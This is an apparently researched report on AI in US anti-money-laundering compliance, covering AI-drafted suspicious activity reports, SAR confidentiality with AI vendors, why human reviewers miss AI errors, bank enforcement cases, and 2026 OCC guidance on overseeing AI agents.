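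The motive is harder to check. Software might flag the claim because no document in the file mentions smuggling. But if the draft cited FinCEN's August analysis of smuggling, which describes similar payments, a simple citation check might accept the claim. The investigator should replace it with what the firm knows and suspects: each transfer was just under $3,000, the amount at which certain federal recordkeeping duties begin, and Northfield may have split the payments to avoid those duties.

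The narrative should also include Cole's explanation and the duplicate invoice number. Police can then test the explanation, perhaps by asking the recipients what work they did. A required field for the customer's explanation would help the software detect when it is missing, but only a person can judge whether the draft presents it fairly.

### Recording the decision before the draft appears

The reviewer sees a finished draft that argues for filing, but not the equally fluent note the same model could have written for closing the case. A reviewer who has not yet formed an opinion may correct the wording without asking whether the conclusion is right. Zhang and colleagues warn that generated explanations can influence analysts even when the bank intends them only as an aid.

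To prevent this, the investigator can record a decision and the reasons for it before the software shows a draft. For Northfield, the note might read: "File. Nine new private recipients, no known business there, duplicate invoice number. Cole says they were temporary workers but sent no contracts." The software saves the note with a timestamp, then writes the draft from it. That would make the invented motive and the missing explanation less likely and much easier to spot.

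DataRobot's *Suspicious activity reporting (SAR)*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes part of this safeguard. The AI writes the narrative only after the analyst confirms the decision. But before deciding, the analyst reads an AI-written summary that includes how likely the alert is to be truly suspicious, and this summary could influence them as much as a draft. It would be safer to show the transactions first and the summary only after the analyst has noted a view.

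The law does not require such a note. If each note takes two minutes, a bank that files 500 reports a day would spend about 17 staff hours a day on them. An early note can also make an investigator reluctant to change their mind, so the system should allow changes and ask for a reason.

Reiss suggests having the investigator write the narrative and the AI check it. This saves less time than having the AI write it, but the investigator still has to work out the argument and may notice a gap in the evidence while writing. The approach makes most sense for complex cases, where the early models also made the most errors.

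The firm should keep the first version of a report and the later edits, whoever writes the draft. The digital rights group EFF criticizes Draft One, a tool for writing police reports, because it does not save its first draft, so nobody can later tell which words came from the software. A firm that did not save first drafts could not find out how often its reviewers correct the AI or which errors they miss.

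### SAR secrecy and AI vendors

The investigator's note shows that the firm will file, so it is as confidential as the report. Federal law prohibits firms from disclosing a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking agencies on September 2, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage firms from reporting and endanger the people who file. The prohibition does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents.

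This distinction matters when a firm uses an outside AI vendor. A list of Northfield's payments consists of underlying facts, although privacy law may still protect it. The prompt "write a SAR narrative about Northfield" reveals that a report exists or is coming, and so does the draft the vendor returns.

The secrecy rules also bind a firm's agents, so a firm can argue that a vendor may process reports on its behalf under the same duty, but the joint statement does not discuss AI vendors. Sharing within a corporate group is also limited. FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* says that banks, securities brokers and certain futures firms may share SARs with a head office or parent, but does not list money services businesses. A money transmitter should therefore get legal advice before letting its parent company run the drafting tool.

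Law360 advises firms to keep control of their prompts as well as their customer data. Firms need to know where the vendor stores both, who can read them, and whether the vendor uses them to train models or serve other customers. A model trained on past narratives might repeat Northfield's name to another firm, and it is difficult to remove one report from a trained model. The contract should prohibit such training and set a date for deleting stored prompts. The firm can keep its own copies.

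The location of the vendor's staff also matters. The law firm Pillsbury notes that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would keep the general prohibition on sharing SARs with personnel outside the United States. If a support engineer abroad opened a log of the drafting prompts, the reporting institution could be in breach even if all its data were stored in the United States.

Masking names, as Co-Investigator AI does, reduces the risk. But Naik and colleagues do not report how often their filter misses a name, and a detailed description of an unusual business can identify it even when its name is masked. OCBC runs its language models on its own premises, so it does not have to send data to an outside model. Each of the three models it tested could run on a single graphics processor, so smaller institutions might be able to do the same.

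### What a bank may tell the customer

Banks had asked regulators how to investigate fraud openly without revealing a SAR. The joint statement lists communications that FinCEN and the banking agencies say would not typically do so:

- asking for information needed to understand the customer relationship
- asking about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds
- asking who sent or will receive a transfer
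- telling a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity
- explaining that the bank rejected a deposit for such reasons
- warning about fraud schemes, including those that use money mules
- communicating account decisions, such as declining a transaction or closing an account

A bank may also discuss dates, amounts and parties with the customer or with another bank. Doing this does not in itself break the secrecy rule, even though a customer who knows the rules may guess from the bank's questions that it has filed a report. The bank would break the rule if it told the customer "we have reported this payment". The agencies advise banks to consider each case separately, and their statement does not change the law.

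According to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*, the statement does not address money services businesses. Northfield's transmitter can still ask Cole about the payments under its own rules, but it cannot assume that every example in the statement applies to it.

AI systems that answer customers create a further risk. If a chat assistant tells most customers that the bank has not reported them but refuses to answer the others, its refusal reveals that the bank has reported them. The assistant should therefore give every customer the same answer.

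## How human review fails and what improves it

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing the AI system's mistake. In experiments, people often miss such mistakes, even after long professional training. In some enforcement cases, firms never gave their staff a realistic chance to look for mistakes.

### Five ways a review can fail

Suppose an AI agent recommends closing the March alert on Northfield Furnishings because the nine strangers are probably temporary workers, and a reviewer wrongly approves. The error has at least five possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

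The reviewer may have looked at the payment history but trusted the agent's explanation more than the nine unfamiliar names. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two forms: overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice.

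Tired reviewers miss things even when no machine gives them advice. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more when the things they are looking for are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If the same holds for case files, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system improves and its errors become rarer.

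Reviewers may approve files without reading them because they have 72 seconds for each one or believe that nobody cares about the answer, rather than because they are tired or trusting.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. A reviewer who has spent two years approving an agent's notes may read the whole Northfield file and no longer see what is odd about it. Much of the writing on this is opinion and survey research, as the review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* shows for trainee doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence from four Polish endoscopy centers. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes during that time may explain the drop, and spotting a growth on a screen is not much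 like investigating a company.

Finally, the agent may repeat mistakes it learned from earlier human reviewers. Suppose reviewers recognize 70 of every 100 reportable cases of a certain kind, and a model trained on their decisions flags the same 70. If reviewers now accept every closure the model recommends and wrongly dismiss one in ten of the flagged cases, the next model learns from 63 cases and the one after that from about 57. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of feedback loop in *Bias in the Loop*. Overload can also start one. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* notes that analysts with far too many alerts have to pick cases arbitrarily, so a model trained on their work learns from a biased selection.

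A firm can have several of these problems at once, but it can test for them separately.

| Failure | How a firm can detect it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers do worse on the same cases when they see the AI's answer |
| Fatigue | Reviewers miss more errors late in a shift or on busy days |
| Approval without reading | Logs show approvals of files whose records nobody opened |
| Loss of skill | Reviewers do worse than they used to on cases without AI help |
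| Feedback loop | People who have not seen the model's output keep disagreeing with it about the same kind of case |

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

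Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three where neither group saw flawed advice, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

The trial was fairly close to compliance work, because professionals under time pressure read fluent text from a language model and were free to disagree with it. In Bretton AI's benchmark, models made the wrong escalation decision about a third of the time, so errors in half of the cases are not as unrealistic as they may seem. The training did not solve the problem, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

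Experience helps reviewers, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
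|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures come from a simulated system with a high error rate, so they are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in a real clinic. Compliance review also differs from radiology because reviewers read records instead of an image and can often look up a disputed fact.

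Beck and colleagues studied that kind of checking. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and included errors of the kinds that language models make. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31 percent of mistakes that they could see only by applying the definitions.

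Reviewers of suspicious activity reports can spot a wrong total more easily than an unsupported claim about motive. Software can already catch most wrong totals, so reviewers are left with the errors they are worst at finding.

Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures through, although they also rejected fewer correct ones. Participants who were skeptical of AI were more accurate overall. A bonus for the best tenth made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. The participants were online workers with no stake in the emissions data, so the percentages would probably differ for investigators who sign their names to a case.

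### Are compliance staff different?

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the other nine used online workers who knew little about the task.

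*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) is closer to financial investigation. It studied analysts who used AI to look for crimes that the same offender might have committed, and who often checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a medical chatbot in which software could not reliably tell which notes were written by doctors who had received the chatbot's report. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the report, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

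The radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Expertise therefore reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

No published experiment appears to have tested how many planted errors compliance analysts catch in AI-written case files. The analysts at OCBC confirmed more money mules with an AI system than with the bank's old rules, and they told Zhang and colleagues that the system's written explanations reduced the mental effort of reviewing alerts. Banks want that benefit, but it could also mean that analysts check less. Until such an experiment is done, a firm has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

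### U.S. Bank limited alerts to match its staff

Every participant in the experiments was given the case to review, but in three American enforcement cases, staff never saw suspicious activity or reached it months late. These cases concern staffing and the coverage of monitoring systems, and none involves generative AI.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014. The bank capped alerts from the six scenarios that generated the most, which let it hire fewer investigators. In 2009 an internal memo described staff as "stretched dangerously thin", and as late as 2012 the bank had only 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, though some may have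 been duplicates, and that the bank had examined fewer than 100.

Another rule stopped the system from raising a new alert on any account it had already flagged in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. In a check of just three scenarios, the rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

U.S. Bank knew what it was missing because it tested activity just below its alert limits. Over one year, an average of half the transactions reviewed in these tests led to a suspicious activity report. In the earlier hypothetical example, 3 percent was enough to justify lowering the threshold. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

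The bank also did not get an independent check of the software. In 2010, the OCC found that the employee who had validated it was also mainly responsible for running it. When the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million.

### When the compliance officer pays

In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN's director said that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine about the caps, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-US Bank Risk Officer Fined Over AML Compliance*. BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer* reports that the OCC brought its own case and found that he had neither corrected the practice nor told his superiors about its possible consequences.

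In a civil case, FinCEN can show that a violation was "willful" by proving that a person or institution acted with reckless disregard or willful blindness. It does not need to prove that they knew they were breaking the law or had a bad motive.

LaFontaine was penalized for failing to act on repeated warnings when he had the authority to do so. The penalty did not depend on a mistaken decision about a single customer. A compliance officer who oversees AI would take a similar risk by ignoring test results that show the AI closing reportable cases. Approving a reasonable closure that turns out to be wrong would be much less risky.

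### TD Bank left most of its activity unmonitored

TD Bank's main problem was that most transactions never entered the monitoring system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank monitored only about 8 percent of its transaction volume. It left out most checks and all domestic automated clearinghouse payments, the electronic transfers Americans use for wages and bills. About $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

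The part that did enter the system produced more alerts than staff could handle. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) records a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018, while compliance spending stayed roughly flat. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of anti-money laundering responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

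The order also contains examples of approval without reading. The BSA officer relied on a subordinate to approve changes to the monitoring scenarios and generally did not review those approvals. The bank produced regular reports on its largest cash customers but had no process to make sure anybody read them. In 2020, one such report listed a supposed clothing company that moved $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst had highlighted the company, but the BSA officer's only comment was to ask for the report less often.

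FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty on TD Bank and found that it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The bank admitted the facts set out in its criminal plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

### Block's alert backlog

Block, the MSB that runs the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. At the 20 minutes per alert assumed earlier, clearing the larger backlog would have taken about 38 analysts a year. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses Block, attributed the backlog to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alert numbers and staffing needs, and to new monitoring tools that generated more alerts.

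Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 129 days to file a SAR after an alert, and 70 of those days passed before an investigation began. The 30-day filing period can start later than the alert, so readers cannot tell from the average exactly how late each report was. Some reports took more than a year, during which potentially criminal activity could continue.

Block had also chosen thresholds it could not justify. When using one vendor's data, it raised no alert on a Bitcoin payment unless the recipient's wallet had more than 1 percent exposure to wallets connected to terrorism, and it blocked payments automatically only when that exposure exceeded 10 percent. NYDFS objected that no risk analysis supported setting the alert threshold above zero.

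Block paid New York $40 million and did not admit the findings, according to Claims Journal (2025). Three months earlier, 48 state regulators had fined Block $80 million and required an independent review of its program (CSBS, *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*). In July 2026, Block reached a further $45 million settlement with a group of attorneys general over fraud controls and advertising (New York Attorney General, *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud*, 2026).

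### How a firm could repeat these mistakes with AI

If a firm adjusts its AI agent to escalate only as many alerts as its investigators can handle, it has in effect recreated U.S. Bank's alert caps. The warning sign is that the firm changes the escalation threshold when staff numbers change but not when tests reveal missed cases.

AI could have cleared much of Block's backlog, but it can also create a backlog by raising more alerts. OCBC's system raised 43 percent more than the rules it was compared with. A firm that installs a better detector therefore needs enough investigators to review the additional alerts. At TD Bank, faster alert review would have made little difference to the 92 percent of transaction volume that the system did not monitor.

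After penalizing U.S. Bank, the government asked a court to order the bank to meet with FinCEN once a year for two years and explain why its staffing and other resources were sufficient (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018). A bank that replaces reviewers with AI agents should be ready to give the same explanation, backed by evidence of how many cases the agents and the remaining reviewers miss.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

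If reviewers miss so much, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Rules that require human oversight assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
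2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight still reassures institutions, so they adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have rejected.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, its makers and users can avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green concludes that rules imposing a general duty of human oversight give a false sense of security, and proposes replacing them. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

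Oversight rules assume capable overseers, but the evidence on whether people are capable is more mixed than Green's argument needs. The crime analysts did check the AI's suggestions, and a reviewer who catches only 30 percent of errors still removes some. People also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of its advantage.

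It is harder to establish whether oversight rules lead institutions to adopt worse systems, because nobody can observe what the same institutions would have done without the rules. Banks with thousands of alerts a day would probably buy AI anyway. But the accountants who validated Bretton AI's agents did give the kind of reassurance Green worries about when they praised a design with mandatory human review. A bank can learn little from that praise unless somebody has measured what the reviewers catch.

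The concern about blame applies less to American banks. The institution remains liable, and U.S. Bank, TD Bank and Block all paid penalties for management failures. FinCEN fined LaFontaine for decisions about staffing and alert limits, but did not fine the overworked investigators. The concern applies more in Britain, where a nominated officer who overlooks grounds for suspicion can go to prison.

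Green's demand for evidence fits banks well, although he wrote about government algorithms and a public vote on a bank's alert software would make little sense. In February 2025 he said that overseers "have many cases to review", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). His argument is strongest against a bank that cites human review as a safeguard without knowing how many errors the reviewers catch. It is a weak argument for removing the reviewers, because removing them would not improve the algorithm.

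### What a low override rate means

Many firms try to measure oversight by counting overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejects or changes the AI's output. The count is cheap but ambiguous. Imagine two teams that each override 1 percent of outputs:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good model, careful reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 11 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
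| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 90 |
| Catches if the firm plants 50 known errors | About 45 | About 5 |

The override rate is identical, and only the planted errors reveal the difference. If reviewers seldom change a correct output, the firm can estimate the model's true error rate:

error rate = override rate ÷ share of planted errors caught.

Suppose reviewers override 1 percent of outputs and catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40 percent. The estimated error rate is then 2.5 percent, with reviewers missing errors in an estimated 1.5 percent of all outputs. With only 50 test cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent, which puts the error rate between 1.9 and 3.6 percent. Even this imprecise estimate is more informative than the override rate alone.

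The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors about as often as real ones. Suppose a firm plants only confused digits, and its reviewers catch 82 percent of them, as Beck and colleagues' participants did. If the model's real errors are errors of judgment, which those participants caught 31 percent of the time, the firm will estimate an error rate of 1.2 percent when the true rate is 3.2 percent. The firm should therefore base its test cases on mistakes the system has made, and report the catch rate separately for each type of error.

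A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent in the month after a software update, the model may have improved, or the update may have made its output harder to reject. The firm should also check a sample of the overrides, because some will have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planting known errors among the cases people review measures their attention and may also improve it. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage for both purposes. Wolfe's results suggest this might help because people search better when targets are less rare. No trial appears to have tested this on compliance staff. Reviewing 50 test cases a month, at 20 minutes each, takes only about 17 hours. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and the software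 must stop planted cases from reaching a customer or FinCEN.

A second reviewer who cannot see the AI's answer can reveal errors that a reviewer influenced by it would accept. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 test cases from a language-model application without seeing the system's pass or fail verdicts. They agreed with each other 83 percent of the time, but with the system only 67 and 63 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most cases get the same verdict. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.36 between the two people, but only 0.17 and 0.00 between each of them and the system.

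The test was small and was not about money laundering, but it shows how far a system's verdicts can differ from those of people who have not seen them. The two people agreed only modestly with each other, so when a blind reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI is not necessarily wrong, and a more senior person has to settle the case. Reviewing every case blind would cancel the savings from automation, so firms should use blind review for a sample of cases and for the most serious decisions.

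A second AI system needs the same precaution. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false earlier verdict can change an AI judge's conclusion even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts also removed some helpful corrections. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer, whether a person or software, to record an independent answer before comparing it with the earlier one.

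Firms can also show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation, so that they record their own judgment first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs least, so firms can expect complaints.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's does not stop people from giving in to the AI afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI from one side of a 25 percent threshold to the other. This corrected an error in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38, or about 7 percent of the 560. The rate among cases where the AI was wrong must have been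 higher, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. The first estimate was still useful, because without it nobody could have counted the harmful changes. A bank could have a colleague review every case in which an investigator switches to the AI's view.

The enforcement cases show that workload limits are necessary, but extra time does not guarantee better judgment. The pathologists were no more likely to make a harmful switch under time pressure, although their estimates were further off. Among Beck and colleagues' participants, total time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though a fuller statistical analysis found that slower people did better. A firm can set the limit by testing how many planted errors reviewers catch at different workloads. If they catch 80 percent at 30 alerts a day and 50 percent at 60, the higher quota is causing them to miss more cases.

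The evidence that training and explanations help is weaker. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, says of automation bias, "You can't train that away" (American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). The results for the doctors in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training, are consistent with his view. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Linking each claim to the payment record behind it should therefore help more than adding more explanation.

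Firms can counter both loss of skill and feedback loops by having every reviewer work some cases from start to finish without AI. If an analyst works one case in twenty this way, the firm has a record of how well its people perform unaided. It also gets decisions that the model has not influenced, which it can use to test the model and train the next version. Ordinary approvals are much less suitable because many only repeat the model's recommendations.

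## How US examiners assess AI and the people overseeing it

A bank that measures how many errors its reviewers catch has something useful to show an examiner, but the examiner may not ask for it. US regulators rewrote much of their material on models, AI and compliance programs in 2026, and most of the new text is not binding.

### What happens in an examination

Federal law requires the banking agencies to review a bank's BSA compliance at every examination. Examiners follow the FFIEC manual. They begin with the bank's own risk assessment, which describes its customers, products and countries, and use it to decide which areas to examine most closely. They then read the latest independent test, the audit that every program must include. The manual gives 12 to 18 months as an example of the interval between audits. If the audit was thorough, examiners can do less testing themselves.

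Examiners next pull a sample of customer files, alerts and SARs and follow each one to its outcome. They also interview the BSA officer and other staff to find out whether people follow the written procedures. The manual treats the decision to file a SAR as a matter of judgment. It tells examiners to focus on the bank's decision process and not to criticize a single missed report unless the failure is significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

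An examiner's sample is a weak check on an AI agent that closes alerts. In the earlier example, an agent closed 6,740 alerts, 20 of them wrongly. A random sample of 50 of those closures has an 86 percent chance of including none of the 20 errors. The examiner therefore depends on the bank's larger tests. Interviews may reveal more than the sample. An examiner can ask a reviewer to open a closed alert, find the payment history, and describe the last time they rejected the agent's conclusion and what happened next.

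FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that the OCC has used streamlined BSA examination procedures for banks with up to $30 billion in assets since February 1, 2026, and that examiners may rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing. This makes the auditor's work more important. An auditor who checks only whether the agent's notes are complete could approve an agent that wrongly closes a quarter of the reportable cases.

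### The April 2026 model guidance leaves out agents

For fifteen years, examiners based their questions about models on guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. Its best-known provision was model validation, an independent check that a model works as intended for its stated use. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money laundering systems.

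On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules not based on statistical theory. If a bank raises alerts with fixed rules, ranks them with a statistical score and closes them with an AI agent, the guidance covers only the score, although the agent makes the most important decision.

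FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that banks should generally validate models covered by the guidance before first using them. They may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent and other controls are in place. Vendor models also need validation and monitoring, and banks should document how they have customized them.

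The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents, but they do not appear to have published that request by early December 2026. It was still only planned in June, according to Reuters, and the regulatory background in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (November 2026) does not mention it. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

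### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC filled part of this gap on November 4 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order adopted "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for what statutes call artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to an ordinary language model that closes alerts. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

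The bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It does not cover state-chartered banks or money services businesses. It creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that most of the bulletin's sentences describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. But examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day, so a compliance officer can reasonably read it as a list of possible questions.

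The framework sorts sixteen components into six pillars. The questions in the last column are examples for an agent that closes alerts and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it concerns | A question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it close alerts on high-risk customers? |
| Risk | What happens if its output is wrong | How many reportable alerts could it close before anyone noticed? |
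| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Could it also change a customer's risk rating? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Who can stop it on a Sunday? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs failures | Who reviews the alerts while it is off? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | When did someone last test it on known cases? |

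The first pillar is stricter than it seems, because the OCC, according to Mayer Brown, suggests that banks state a system's limits "in terms that can be tested". "Handles routine alerts efficiently" is too vague to test, but a bank can test "Closes alerts on customers rated low or medium with fewer than ten counterparties, and escalates the rest". Under that rule, the agent must escalate the alert on Northfield Furnishings, which has twelve counterparties. If the agent closed it instead, the OCC might treat the closure as a control failure even if Northfield turned out to be innocent.

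### Section 2.3 on human oversight

Section 2.3 of the framework covers the people overseeing AI. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves outputs in advance, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system live and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the right level of human involvement may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions can be reversed, and the volume of work.

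Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. These conditions largely match those that Sterz and colleagues reached by philosophical argument. Greenberg Traurig also report the OCC's concern that high volumes of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, may undermine oversight. The OCC calls the worst case "a nominal click", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

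Under this section, a bank would struggle to defend having one reviewer approve 400 notes a day, at 72 seconds each. But the OCC sets no maximum workload, so the bank has to choose a limit and show why it is low enough.

When a bank only samples closed alerts at the end of the month, nobody approves the closures beforehand or watches them as they happen, so the arrangement is neither "human in the loop" nor "human on the loop". Sampling can still be a sensible choice for routine alerts, but the bank should call it sampling, because an examiner who hears "human on the loop" will ask who was watching and what they could have stopped.

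### The risk tiers

The framework's four tiers are illustrative, and examiners do not have to apply them. The tiers are based on seven factors listed by Steptoe: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from). Crowell & Moring reproduces the tiers, which are shortened here.

| Tier | Typical profile | Some of the OCC's examples |
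|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversal | Autonomous payments; releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop | Disposition of anti-money laundering alerts; assisted loan underwriting |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; human in the loop; reversible | Summarizing documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No customer data and no direct action | General questions from employees |

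Alert disposition means deciding whether to close or escalate an alert, so an agent that does first-line review belongs in the second tier. The examples do not include sanctions matches or SAR drafting, but a bank can reason from them. Releasing a payment held for a possible sanctions match closely resembles releasing a fraud hold, because the money may be impossible to recover, and that points to the first tier. Drafting a SAR narrative resembles summarizing documents for a credit memo, but SARs contain some of the most sensitive data a bank has, so the second tier is safer.

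The scheme's weakness is that a system's tier depends partly on the oversight a bank claims to have. An agent that recommends closing alerts looks like a third-tier system if a person must approve each closure. If that person approves everything unread, the agent is in effect closing alerts by itself without the stricter controls. Crowell & Moring expect that banks may need to substantiate the oversight their risk assessments rely on, and suggest keeping records of approvals and interventions. A bank with a low override rate would need more evidence than these records, since the rate can be low because the model is good or because reviewers are inattentive.

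### Testing, records and audit

Traditional validation tests a model once and approves it for a period. According to National Law Review, the OCC thinks this may not be enough for systems that can give different answers to the same question, change often or depend on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig lists methods mentioned in the framework, including adversarial tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and using a language model as a judge.

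One easy test is to run the same 300 alerts through the agent five times. If the outcome changes for 12 of them, chance partly determines whether anyone investigates those 4 percent, and the bank can send similar alerts to a person.

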